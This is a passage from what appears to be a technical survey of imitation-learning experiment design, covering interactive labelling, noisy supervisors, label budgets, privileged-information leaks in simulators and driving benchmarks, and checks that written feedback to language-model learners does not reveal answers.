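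The comparison also depends on what is counted. Foster and colleagues count recorded episodes, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states and reach a different conclusion about which method is better. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner runs an episode, the supervisor labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the learner updates before the next episode. Let $c$ be the effort of providing such a label relative to one in a recording. For the same total effort, STAGGER has a better guarantee than cloning if $c$ is well below $R/u$. If an episode's reward can reach 100 and a mistake loses at most 2, $R/u$ is 50, so STAGGER can keep this advantage even when an interactive label takes many times the effort of a recorded one. On four simulated locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps each, STAGGER with half as many labels matched or beat cloning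 on several, with less of an advantage on the easier ones.

All of these guarantees assume a faultless supervisor. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies one that follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise takes an action from a noise distribution. The learner has to match the good policy, not the noisy one. In the worst case, the noise multiplies the number of episodes needed to learn from recordings by about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. For 100 steps, that factor is 2.8 at 1 per cent noise, about 187 at 5 per cent, and nearly 8 billion at 20 per cent. If the learner can query the supervisor in the states it reaches itself, the number of episodes grows only as a power of $T$. Once a noisy demonstrator strays, the rest of its recording comes from states that a good policy would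 never visit. When the learner chooses the actions, a bad label doesn't determine the next state, so the learner can stay in states that a good policy would visit.

They tested this by training small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. The noisy supervisor had a 20 per cent chance of corrupting each token, and after its first error all the remaining tokens were random. Only about one in a thousand recordings of a 31-token chain would therefore be free of errors. The clone learned nothing from these recordings, even after more than a million interactions. Ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the learner generates text by random sampling and the supervisor scores it, also failed. The method that worked made the learner always write its most probable token, so that its own sampling errors did not spoil the states on which it queried the supervisor.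 When the supervisor made no errors, the clone learned fastest.

A second test used grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter model supervising a 270-million-parameter learner. The on-policy methods beat cloning even when the supervisor was clean, perhaps because the learner was too small to reproduce its supervisor exactly. Cloning could therefore have an advantage in experiments that use only a perfect supervisor and a learner able to copy it, but lose that advantage when either condition fails. The theory is also limited because most of it assumes that the learner knows the noise rate and distribution.

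### One frozen supervisor and equal numbers of labels

DAgger usually ends up with more labels than the clone it started from, so its advantage might come from quantity alone. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) ran the controls needed to rule this out. Their robot arm pushes objects around a crowded tray until it can grasp a particular one, hiding some of the objects from the camera as it pushes. The supervisor is a frozen policy that was trained by reinforcement learning with access to every object's position. The learner gets only the objects currently in view, its own position, a memory of earlier steps, and a plan that the supervisor computed once before the arm moved.

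Each label gives the supervisor's probabilities for 16 possible movements. All learners had the same architecture and inputs, and each final policy received 10,000 training updates. The experiment used 178 validation scenes to choose between versions and 511 other scenes for testing. Test results are averages over three random seeds.

| Training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's states | 26,373 | 66.7% |
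| Learner's states | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Supervisor's states | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| DAgger, three rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |
| The supervisor itself | n/a | 96.7% |

Quadrupling the number of labels on the supervisor's states gained 12 points, while moving the labels to the learner's states without adding any gained 21. The comparison at the larger budget is stricter, because the states in the second row came from an earlier learner whose own training labels apparently fall outside the 26,373. DAgger's 111,555 labels include the supervisor-driven ones that started it off, and it still leads by 11.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 9.5 to 14.4. However, DAgger fits a new learner from scratch in every round, so it uses about four times as much training computation to produce a policy that itself received 10,000 updates.

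The supervisor's initial plan gives the learner extra information, but every learner in the table had access to it. The researchers also shifted each object by up to 15 millimetres in each direction after computing the plan, so it describes a slightly different scene from the one the robot faced. An arm that replayed the plan unchanged succeeded 43.4 per cent of the time.

### Feedback in words: LLF-Bench

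A sentence can carry any of the signals in the corridor table, depending on what the supervisor puts into it. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, built a benchmark in which the experimenter sets this directly. It has eight sets of tasks:

| Task set | What the learner does | Steps per episode | Feedback types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Finds the best-paying of several options | 1 | All five |
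| Poem | Writes a poem with set numbers of lines and syllables | 1 | All five |
| Film recommendation | Suggests titles that fit a user's stated tastes | 1 | All five |
| Optimisation | Proposes inputs that make an unknown function small | 10 | All five |
| Parking | Steers a car into a space | 100 | Performance and both kinds of hindsight |
| Grid world | Finds the room with the treasure | 20 | All five |
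| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a text game | 100 | All five |
| Meta-World | Moves objects with a simulated robot arm | 30 | All except what to avoid |

The five feedback types come from education research. One describes current performance, such as the reward just earned. Two explain why a past action was good or why one was bad, and the other two suggest a next action or name one to avoid. In the grid world, a learner at a junction of four doors could receive feedback that the door it just used was a mistake, that it should go north next, or that it should not go west. The suggestion to go north narrows the choice to one door, while the warning still leaves three. An experimenter can switch on any subset of the types, have the benchmark draw a random subset at each step, or switch feedback off as a control.

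The supervisor's knowledge takes a different form in each set of tasks. In the optimisation tasks it is the gradient of the function, and in the poem tasks it is a pronouncing dictionary that gives syllable counts. For ALFWorld, the program that writes the feedback has an optimal trajectory for the episode, the latest reward and the list of valid commands. The learner also gets the list of valid commands and a description of what it can see, but it receives information about the trajectory and the reward only through the feedback sentence. A forward-looking sentence can name the next action on the optimal trajectory, which makes it a DAgger label in words, and a carelessly written one could reveal much more of the answer. A single trajectory also directly provides advice only for states on its own path, so a learner that has left that path needs either a newly computed trajectory or advice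 on how to get back.

Cheng and colleagues vary the wording and the tasks to guard against learners that are tuned to one phrasing or layout. Each instruction and each type of feedback has roughly 4 to 20 hand-checked paraphrases, and the benchmark picks one at random. On a reset, the bandit tasks reorder their options, the grid world can change which rooms connect, and ALFWorld can switch to a new chore in a new house. A random seed makes these variations repeatable. The benchmark uses templates for the wording because feedback written by a language model, as in the earlier benchmark MINT, costs more and varies in ways the experimenter doesn't control.

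The benchmark also returns a numerical reward after every action, for scoring. By convention the learner never sees it, but the same function call returns both the reward and the observation, so the experimenter's code has to withhold the reward. Performance feedback can also include the reward in a sentence, and the default setting turns on every feedback type a task supports. Experimenters testing advice alone have to turn performance feedback off.

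### Matching the signal to the question, and counting fairly

To test whether it matters which situations receive labels, an experimenter should use action labels throughout and change only who controls the agent, as Boyalakuntla and colleagues did. If one condition also received verbal feedback or grades, their effect would be hard to separate from that of the situations. Success-or-failure signals and right-or-wrong verdicts are better for testing how much a learner can work out for itself, because it must still find a better action. Preferences suit tests of whether the learner has picked up the aim of the task, for instance whether it still acts well from a starting point that no demonstration covered. Verbal feedback suits tests of whether a language model can use advice at all, with a no-feedback condition to measure what it could already do. Demonstrations belong in nearly every such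 study as the baseline, provided their number is set fairly.

Setting it fairly takes more than one count. A *label* is a piece of teaching that enters training, a *query* is a request to the supervisor, and an *environment step* is one action carried out in the simulator. Queries and labels come apart when the supervisor declines to answer or the experimenter discards some answers. Environment steps come apart from both. Here is what 10,000 labels can mean in a task of 100 steps:

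| Method | Who drives | Episodes | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Supervisor | 100 | 10,000 |
| DAgger, every state labelled | Mostly the learner | 100 | 10,000 |
| STAGGER, one label per episode | Learner | 10,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Success or failure | Learner | 10,000 | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Cloning with nine invented states per recorded one | Supervisor | 10 | 1,000 |

Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022) tested the method in the last row on simulated bodies, in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*. They made small random changes to each recorded state and queried the supervisor for the action it would take there. This worked in a peg-insertion task where plain cloning failed and the learner had camera images in place of the target's position. The method needs very few episodes but many queries. It also needs a supervisor that can choose actions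 for states nobody has reached, which a program can do but a person usually can't.

No single count is right for every study. If the supervisor is a program that takes little compute and the simulator is slow, environment steps are the quantity to match, and STAGGER looks inefficient. If the results are meant to inform work with human teachers, labels are the scarce item, and a person may find it harder to label the learner's mistakes than to do the task. Li and Zhang define the budget as $TN_d + cN_q$ for $N_d$ demonstrations of $T$ steps and $N_q$ interactive labels, each counted as $c$ demonstration steps. At $c = 3$, 100 demonstrations in the table use the same budget as 3,333 interactive labels. Since the true value of $c$ is seldom known, an experimenter can report the scores at several values and state the one at which the ranking changes.

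## Keeping privileged information out of the learner's reach

A comparison is unfair if only one learner has access to the supervisor's privileged information, even if all learners get the same number of labels and environment steps. There are three reasons to withhold this information, and each has exceptions.

If a learner can read the optimal policy, its score measures that access rather than learning. Suppose the exit of the three-cell corridor is on a random side in each episode, and the program writes the supervisor's recommended action into the learner's input. A clone can fit every recording by copying that field, and it will score perfectly while the field is there without having learned anything about finding exits. This isn't a problem when the skill under study is using advice at test time, as in LLF-Bench. Access can also lower a score, as some of the cases below show.

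Methods that receive unequal information can't be ranked. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared two driving planners, UniAD and VAD, by the average distance between the path each one planned and the path a human driver took. Both planners can use the car's *ego status*, meaning its own speed, acceleration and heading. When only the module that builds an overhead view received it, UniAD's error was 0.66 metres and VAD's was 0.72. When the planning module received it too, the errors were 0.46 and 0.37. If only VAD's planning module received ego status, VAD would appear to lead by 0.29 metres, but its lead is 0.09 when both planning modules receive it. Unequal information is acceptable when an experiment tests its effect by running the same method with and without it.

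A policy fails at test time if it loses information it relies on, but losing an input it barely uses does little harm. When Li and colleagues blanked all of VAD's camera images, its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. A real car can measure its speed, but a robot that relied as heavily on a variable from the simulator's memory would have no substitute for it outside the simulator.

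### What exactly is withheld

The supervisor's labels may depend on the privileged information, but the learner's inputs may not. In symbols, with $o_{1:t}$ for the observations so far and $a_{1:t-1}$ for the past actions:

$$a^{\text{sup}}_t=\pi^{\text{sup}}(s_t),\qquad \hat a_t=\pi_\theta(o_{1:t},\,a_{1:t-1})$$

The label $a^{\text{sup}}_t$ is used only in the training loss. If the supervisor turns left because its privileged information places the treasure there, the label passes some of that information to the learner, and this is the permitted route. Song and colleagues let the training program record states, observations, actions and rewards, but require it to produce a policy that runs on observations and past actions. They measure that policy's shortfall against the best policy of the same kind, called the best uninformed policy, rather than against the supervisor.

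A learner may also infer the hidden state from its own observations, which does not count as a leak. For example, a driver may conclude that a hidden traffic light is green after seeing the lorry in front move off.

### Simulator variables in the observation

A simulator holds the hidden state in the same memory as the observations, so one line of code can mix them. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) documents a deliberate case. Its tasks include a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper, whose true reward at each step is

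$$\dot x_t-0.1\lVert a_t\rVert^2-3(z_t-1.3)^2,$$

where $\dot x_t$ is the forward velocity of the robot's centre of mass, $a_t$ the action and $z_t$ the height of the centre of mass. The researchers added that velocity to the state so that they could compute the reward from it. A learner given this state can read the main term of the reward directly. Methods that all receive the same state can still be compared with each other, but not with results from the ordinary version of the task. A separate log for the evaluator would have served the same purpose without touching the learner's input.

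In lecture notes, Lee warns against accidentally giving the learner exact velocity, contact labels or the simulator's terrain map if the real robot won't have them. The learner can also be given the reward by accident, as could happen in LLF-Bench.

### Episode endings that reveal the reward

In many simulated tasks, an episode stops as soon as the robot falls over. A learner that gets any constant positive reward per step then collects more by staying upright, so it can learn to balance without a teacher.

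In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested GAIL, an adversarial imitation method in which a classifier estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the supervisor, and the learner receives $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward. They left the classifier untrained, so $D$ was always 0.5 and every step earned a reward of 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the learner scored around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning. Cloning was at a disadvantage because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each recording. They say that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has full recordings.

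A reward that is always negative, such as $\log D$, has the opposite effect and makes the learner end the episode as soon as it can. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave et al., 2020) includes two tiny tasks designed to detect both biases. In each, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. The reward for every step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than a random agent in the second, while a third succeeded in the second and failed in the first. A benchmark with only one of the tasks would have shown a large difference between programs that are supposed to implement the same algorithm.

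Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that this can still fail when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. The documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, raises the more basic objection that the remedy lets all algorithms exploit the endings equally, but the endings still reveal information about the reward. In MountainCar and CartPole, two standard test tasks, an algorithm only needs to learn a single bit, the sign of the reward.

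The library's developers therefore recommend fixed-length episodes, and by default the software blocks training of adversarial or preference-based methods on variable-length ones. It doesn't check episode length for cloning and DAgger, which learn from single steps and can't use information about when an episode ends. Comparing cloning with GAIL on a variable-length task thus gives GAIL information that cloning can't use.

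### Inputs that echo the supervisor's last action

The best-known example of a harmful input is a dashboard light. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two clones of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked. The first clone learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. When this clone drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so the clone doesn't brake for pedestrians. Mistaking something that accompanies the supervisor's action for its cause is called *causal confusion*. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the hazard that made the driver brake is a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

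De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard only as an illustration. They tested the idea on MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The control replaced the previous action with random noise for MountainCar and Hopper, and used the original images for the Atari games. Both versions used the same network and the same demonstrations, and both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the clones acted for themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the controls, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the previous action scored lower than the control even though its prediction error was also lower.

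For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce measurements by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. Both clones saw an overhead image, and one also saw where the car had recently been:

| Clone | Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

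The clone with history predicted the recordings better but drove 46 per cent less distance. The collision counts vary a lot (±5.72 and ±2.55), so the distance is the more reliable result.

Past actions are a legitimate input in principle, because an agent always has access to its own. But the past actions in a recording are the supervisor's, chosen with privileged information, so a clone that relies on them may latch at test time, when the past actions are its own. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving their learners the last three observations and no actions.

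Correlations in the data don't show which inputs are safe to give the learner. In the altered MountainCar, the previous action shares 0.654 bits of information with the supervisor's current action, while the two variables that the supervisor responds to share 0.377 and 0.707 bits. De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then search for the subset of inputs that gives the best performance. They search either by querying the supervisor or by running the policies and comparing their returns. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns came close to the unconfounded clone's performance after tens of episodes, but it uses the true reward, which isn't available in ordinary cloning.

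### Ego status in driving benchmarks

Many driving planners are tested *open loop*. The program plans a path for the next few seconds, the evaluator compares it with what a human driver did, and the recording continues regardless of the plan. nuScenes is a widely used dataset for this. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a small network that received the car's past path and motion but no camera or laser data. Its average error was about 20 per cent lower than that of planners that used such data.

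The past path comes from the human driver, so Li and colleagues removed it as a possible leak of the labels. Their version, Ego-MLP, receives only ego status and a command such as "turn left". They also tried a rule that goes straight on at the current speed, and added a count of how often each planned path runs into a kerb:

| Planner | Cameras | Ego status in the planner | Average error | Kerb collisions |
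|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Straight on | No | Speed only | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |

(Rows marked "No" are versions with no ego status anywhere in the system.) Going straight gives a lower average error than both camera-only planners, and the blind network has the lowest average error of all. One reason is that 73.9 per cent of the data is driving straight ahead. Another is that the input includes the human driver's speed and acceleration, which reflect decisions the driver has already made, such as slowing down for a pedestrian.

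This is the same problem as the dashboard light, but here it raises the score. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, the learner took over the controls, so its observations no longer contained traces of the supervisor's actions, and performance fell. In an open-loop test, the human keeps driving, so those traces remain and the score rises.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing as quick and still useful, and blames the test data and metrics for its faults. Li and colleagues' results partly support this. When they trained their own planner to recognise the map as well, its rate of collisions with other road users rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight stretches but fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent on turns. On a benchmark made up mostly of turns, the map training would therefore have lowered the overall collision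 rate. Even with better scenes, however, the speed reading would still reflect the human driver's decisions, so results with and without ego status still need separate tables.

### Layouts the learner can memorise

If the treasure is in the same room in every episode, the learner can memorize its position from the supervisor's labels and no longer has to search for it. The labels are a permitted source of information, but a test in the same layout no longer measures searching. The original three-cell corridor has this fault because its exit is always on the right, so a learner that ignores its input and always steps right is optimal. If the exit were on a random side, that learner would succeed half the time.

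Drawing a new problem for every episode removes the shortcut and can greatly change how well a method appears to perform. In Freire and colleagues' suite, cloning often came close to the optimal score, but it scored close to random on curve following and number sorting, which use a new curve or list each time. Freire and colleagues suspect that cloning has more trouble than reward learning with states it has not seen. Those two tasks also have large continuous state spaces, so the low scores can't be attributed to the loss of memorisation alone.

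### Settings chosen with the true reward

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines imitation learning by the learner not being told the reward. Scoring the finished policy with the true reward is compatible with this definition, and *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) calls it the standard way to evaluate. But if the experimenter also uses that reward to choose the learning rate or the checkpoint at which to stop, the reward influences the learner even though the learner's program never sees it.

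These searches can be large. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) reports trying 50 settings, with three runs each, for every algorithm on every task. Suppose all 50 settings were equally good and an experimenter picked the one with the highest average return. If the returns of single runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, that average would overstate the setting's performance by about $1.3\sigma$. New runs of the chosen setting would correct this error, but the reward would still have been used to choose it.

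Choosing among 50 settings can pass on up to 5.6 bits, which is very little compared with thousands of labels but more than the one bit that was enough in CartPole. That bit was whether long episodes are good. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that choosing between GAIL's positive and negative reward formulas already requires knowing this, so even the choice of formula can pass it on.

Selecting by prediction error on held-out demonstrations needs no reward, but in the driving results above it would have chosen the clone with history, which drove 145 units, over the one that drove 269. An experimenter can instead measure disagreement with the supervisor in states that the learner reaches, and count the extra queries. An experimenter can also select by true return on separate validation environments, using the same number of episodes for every method and reporting that number. The result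 is no longer imitation without reward, but the comparison is even.

The methods being compared must also receive equal tuning effort. For one of its tasks, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) tuned the learning rate on a competing method and used that rate for all methods, so that its own method would not benefit from extra tuning.

### A critic that sees the full state

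Actor-critic training is a form of reinforcement learning with two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* predicts the return, and training makes an action more likely if the outcome is better than the critic predicted. Only the actor is needed after training. In the *asymmetric* version, the critic receives the simulator's full state while the actor receives only observations.

Giving the critic privileged information is legitimate under the rule for inputs, since no privileged variable enters the policy. But Baisero and Amato (2021) showed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that a critic given *only* the state can train the policy incorrectly. In one of their tasks, the agent reaches a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and can learn which is which by first visiting a priest. Suppose the reward is 1 for heaven and −1 for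 hell. At the fork, an agent that has visited the priest can expect 1, while an agent that has to guess can expect 0. The state, meaning the agent's position and heaven's, is the same in both cases. If half the agents arriving at the fork have visited the priest, the critic predicts 0.5 for all of them, so its predictions don't reflect the value of the visit.

Baisero and Amato's correction is to give the critic the history $h$ of observations and actions as well as the state $s$. They prove that its values are then right on average for an agent that knows only the history:

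$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big]$$

An agent that always goes left without asking gets a value of 1 when heaven is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The average, 0, is the correct value for an agent that doesn't know which side heaven is on. Giving the critic the state therefore makes it easier to train without changing, on average, what the actor should learn from it.

They tested three critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. The critic with both history and state was the only one to solve the two heaven-and-hell tasks. It did better or learned faster than the others on two shopping tasks, and matched the best of them on the remaining four. The state-only critic was competitive on only one task. Earlier successes with state-only critics are weak evidence against this result, because in the robot experiments that introduced those critics, each image showed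 the whole workspace and little was hidden.

An asymmetric critic is legitimate if the actor's inputs meet the rule throughout training and testing, nobody uses the critic to choose actions at test time, and the write-up states what the critic saw. It is most naturally compared with other methods that use the full state in training, including cloning from an informed supervisor. A comparison with an ordinary actor-critic measures how much access to the state helps, but it isn't an equal test of the two algorithms. The comparison with cloning is also uneven, because only the critic learns from the true reward. Song and colleagues note that cloning an informed supervisor fails to encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information, such as visiting the priest, and that asymmetric training is needed in such cases.

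### An audit for leaks

No single check finds every leak, so an audit needs several:

| Check | Sign of a leak | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List every input and every tuning decision | A variable absent at test time, or a choice made with the true reward | Information inside an innocent-looking field or module |
| Shuffle the suspect variable between episodes and retrain | The score changes | A second copy of the same information |
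| Train a learner without observations | It beats chance | A leak inside the observations |
| Predict the hidden variable from the first input | Better than guessing, with no legitimate clue in view | Leaks that begin later, or that the predictor is too weak to find |
| Test on fresh environments | The score collapses | A leak present in every environment |

The experimenter should trace each input on the list back to the code that produces it. UniAD's official version did not use ego status in its planning module, but did use it in the module that builds the overhead view. Removing ego status from that module raised the error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres. In the list of decisions, the experimenter should record the number used to choose each setting and checkpoint, and how many alternatives they tried.

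Shuffling replaces the suspect variable in each episode with its value from another episode and leaves the labels unchanged. De Haan and colleagues' noise control works in the same way. A rise in the score after shuffling is as much a warning as a fall. Retraining matters because changing an input only at test time shows what one finished policy relies on, not how well a learner could have done without that input. Shuffling has no effect if the variable has the same value in every episode.

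Ego-MLP is close to a learner without observations, since it has no view of the road. The teaching signal also needs to be tested by removing it. Kostrikov and colleagues did this with an untrained classifier, which left the learner without a teacher, and the score on Hopper revealed a leak that inspecting the inputs would have missed.

For the prediction check, the experimenter trains a separate classifier to predict the hidden variable from what the learner receives before it acts. If the treasure is in one of four equally likely rooms, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Over 400 test episodes, a score above about 29 per cent is unlikely to be luck. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because the classifier may have failed to find it. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the hidden state of simulated walkers from recent observations and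 found persistent errors, especially in the early steps, but they caution that these errors may come from the network or its training.

A test at the first step also cannot detect an echo of the supervisor's actions, because the echo starts at the second step. Later in the episode, the experimenter can compare two predictors of the hidden information, one that gets only the approved observations and one that also gets the suspect field. If the first predictor does well, as it should once the agent has visited the priest, the learner can legitimately infer the hidden information. If adding the field clearly improves the predictions, that suggests a leak.

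Fresh environments should differ in layout, starting position and random seed. A poor score there also needs careful interpretation, because a clone can fail without having memorised anything. In another of Freire and colleagues' tasks, the supervisor starts at the root of a branching path and always heads for the best endpoint, while the learner starts on a branch that the supervisor never enters. The demonstrations therefore don't show which endpoint on that branch is better.

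## Checking that written feedback does not give away the answer

A leak audit checks whether privileged information reaches the learner outside the teaching signal. When the signal is a written comment, the comment itself can also give away the answer. An action label in the three-cell corridor carries at most 1.58 bits, however much the supervisor knows, but a supervisor writing freely can state the answer, hint at it, or rule out alternatives until only one is left. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the answer a comment may contain and then check that the comments stay within that limit.

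### Grades of disclosure

Published definitions of a leak differ in breadth. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as tutors, counts a comment as a leak if it states part of the final answer, an equivalent form of it, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to work out. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which uses hints to guide models through mathematics problems, counts only the final answer and expressions equal to it.

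Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A learner forgets the overlap and answers 53. The supervisor could reply in any of these ways:

| Comment | What the learner still has to do | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
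| "53 is wrong." | Find the mistake and correct it | No leak | No leak |
| "You counted some numbers twice." | Work out which numbers, and how many | No leak | No leak |
| "You counted 6 numbers twice." | Subtract 6 from 53 | Leak | No leak |
| "The answer is three less than 50." | Subtract 3 from 50 | Leak | Leak |

A program that searches the comments for "47" would pass all four. The third comment is fair in an experiment that tests whether a learner can apply a correction, but not in one that tests whether it can find the overlap itself. A reported leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without the definition of a leak used to measure it.

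### One model as both supervisor and learner

Klissarov and colleagues instructed the supervisor, which can be the same model as the learner, to guide the learner without revealing the reference solution. In LEAP, a method for training language-model agents, the supervisor is similarly told not to reveal the privileged state. Klissarov and colleagues then used a program to search each comment for the solution, and a model judge to decide, from the question, solution and comment, whether the comment revealed the solution. On average, these checks flagged 0.3 per cent of cases.

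Before any special training, GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models solved more problems with each round of comments but left many unsolved. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same at first on HardMath2, a set of hard applied mathematics problems, but GPT-5 improved more with comments. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, on conversations with the supervisor. It did about as well on the first attempt as versions trained without conversations, and its lead over them grew with each later turn.

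A rising curve could mean that the learner is learning from the feedback or that the feedback gives away the answer. A companion study, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence against leaks. It measured the probability the learner assigned to the correct answer after each comment. This probability rose steadily for a learner trained on conversations with feedback, but showed no clear trend for the untrained model. If the comments had stated the answers, it should have risen for both.

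The 0.3 per cent covers revealed solutions, not intermediate results. In one conversation that Klissarov and colleagues print, the learner had derived an equation for how a solution behaves near a boundary, and the supervisor replied that the term −2*y* should not be in it. Deleting that term gives the right equation, and the learner's next answer was correct. The supervisor's reply is like the third comment in the table. *EduFair-Bench* would probably count it as a leak, but a detector for the final solution would have no basis for flagging it.

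### Masking the final answer

Some experimenters edit the comments before the learner sees them. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave learners up to ten attempts at problems from nine sets. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini received the question, all earlier attempts and comments, the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. It had to identify the wrong steps or explain how to reach the answer without revealing it. A program then replaced any complete statement of the answer with "[masked]".

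The definition of the answer varied with the task. The program masked every way of writing the correct letter in multiple-choice questions and every accepted alias in trivia questions. For five-digit multiplication, it also masked partial products, because a worked solution splits 19,365 × 12,534 into four smaller products, and a learner that receives all four only has to add them up. For multiplication in base 16, Jiang and colleagues masked only the final sum and left the partial products visible. The learners found these problems much harder, and none got more than 20 per cent of them right.

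Masking can also reveal the answer it is meant to hide. If a comment discusses options A, C and D by letter and calls the fourth "[masked]", the learner can work out that B is correct. Jiang and colleagues checked that their learners did not try to guess the masked text. Even so, masking every option letter would be safer.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, which consists of competition mathematics problems, even the best learners stayed 15 to 25 per cent below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 per cent. For two versions of Claude 3.7, a model judge attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of the remaining errors, depending on the task, to the learner not following clear advice. The comments could still have leaked answers, since a learner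 that ignores clear advice may ignore a leaked answer too. Training can make a learner more likely to use leaked answers, because rewarding correct answers also rewards finding them in the comments.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, adapted this masking procedure to a supervisor that edits the learner's work. One model writes a comment that names the earliest serious error and suggests a fix. A second model rewrites the faulty sentence in the learner's answer and deletes the later text that depends on it, and the learner continues from there. Choi and colleagues masked the correct answer in the comments and cut it from the edits. They counted only an explicit statement of the answer as a leak, so they left the suggested fixes in.

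That fix was responsible for much of the improvement. Choi and colleagues also tested comments that located the error without saying how to correct it. With ordinary written comments and no editing, two small models got these results:

| Learner and problems | First attempt | After nine rounds, with a suggested fix | After nine rounds, error located only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 15.9% |
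| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% |

On GPQA, the suggested fix accounts for 30 points of Qwen's 36-point improvement. Some of that gain comes from ordinary teaching, but some may come from intermediate results that leave the model little to work out. Masking the final answer does not show how much comes from each.

Choi and colleagues openly gave away answers in their feedback on logic puzzles, in which the learner fills a grid from clues. Each round of feedback gave the correct values of up to four wrong cells, so nine rounds could give 36 values, enough to fill the largest grid. This suits their purpose of measuring whether a learner accepts and keeps corrections, but the scores would be poor evidence that it can solve the puzzles.

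### Teaching the task or the test

Many tasks have no single correct answer, and a grader scores them against a rubric, a list of requirements. The rubric is then the privileged information. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested whether comments help more when the supervisor has read it. Five models each attempted 30 tasks that depend on specialist knowledge, with up to five attempts per task. The researchers took the requirements that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best later attempt met:

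| What the learner received before trying again | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a supervisor without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Comments from a supervisor with the rubric | 73.8% |

Comments written without the rubric were no more useful than retrying with no comments. If the table had no retry row, an experimenter might have credited those comments with more than a third of the repairs.

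For two of the five models, the supervisor with the rubric gave direct instructions, while the one without it asked probing questions. The other three models received questions from both supervisors. They still met 70 to 75 per cent of the previously failed requirements when the supervisor had the rubric, compared with 31 to 44 per cent when it did not, so style does not explain the gap.

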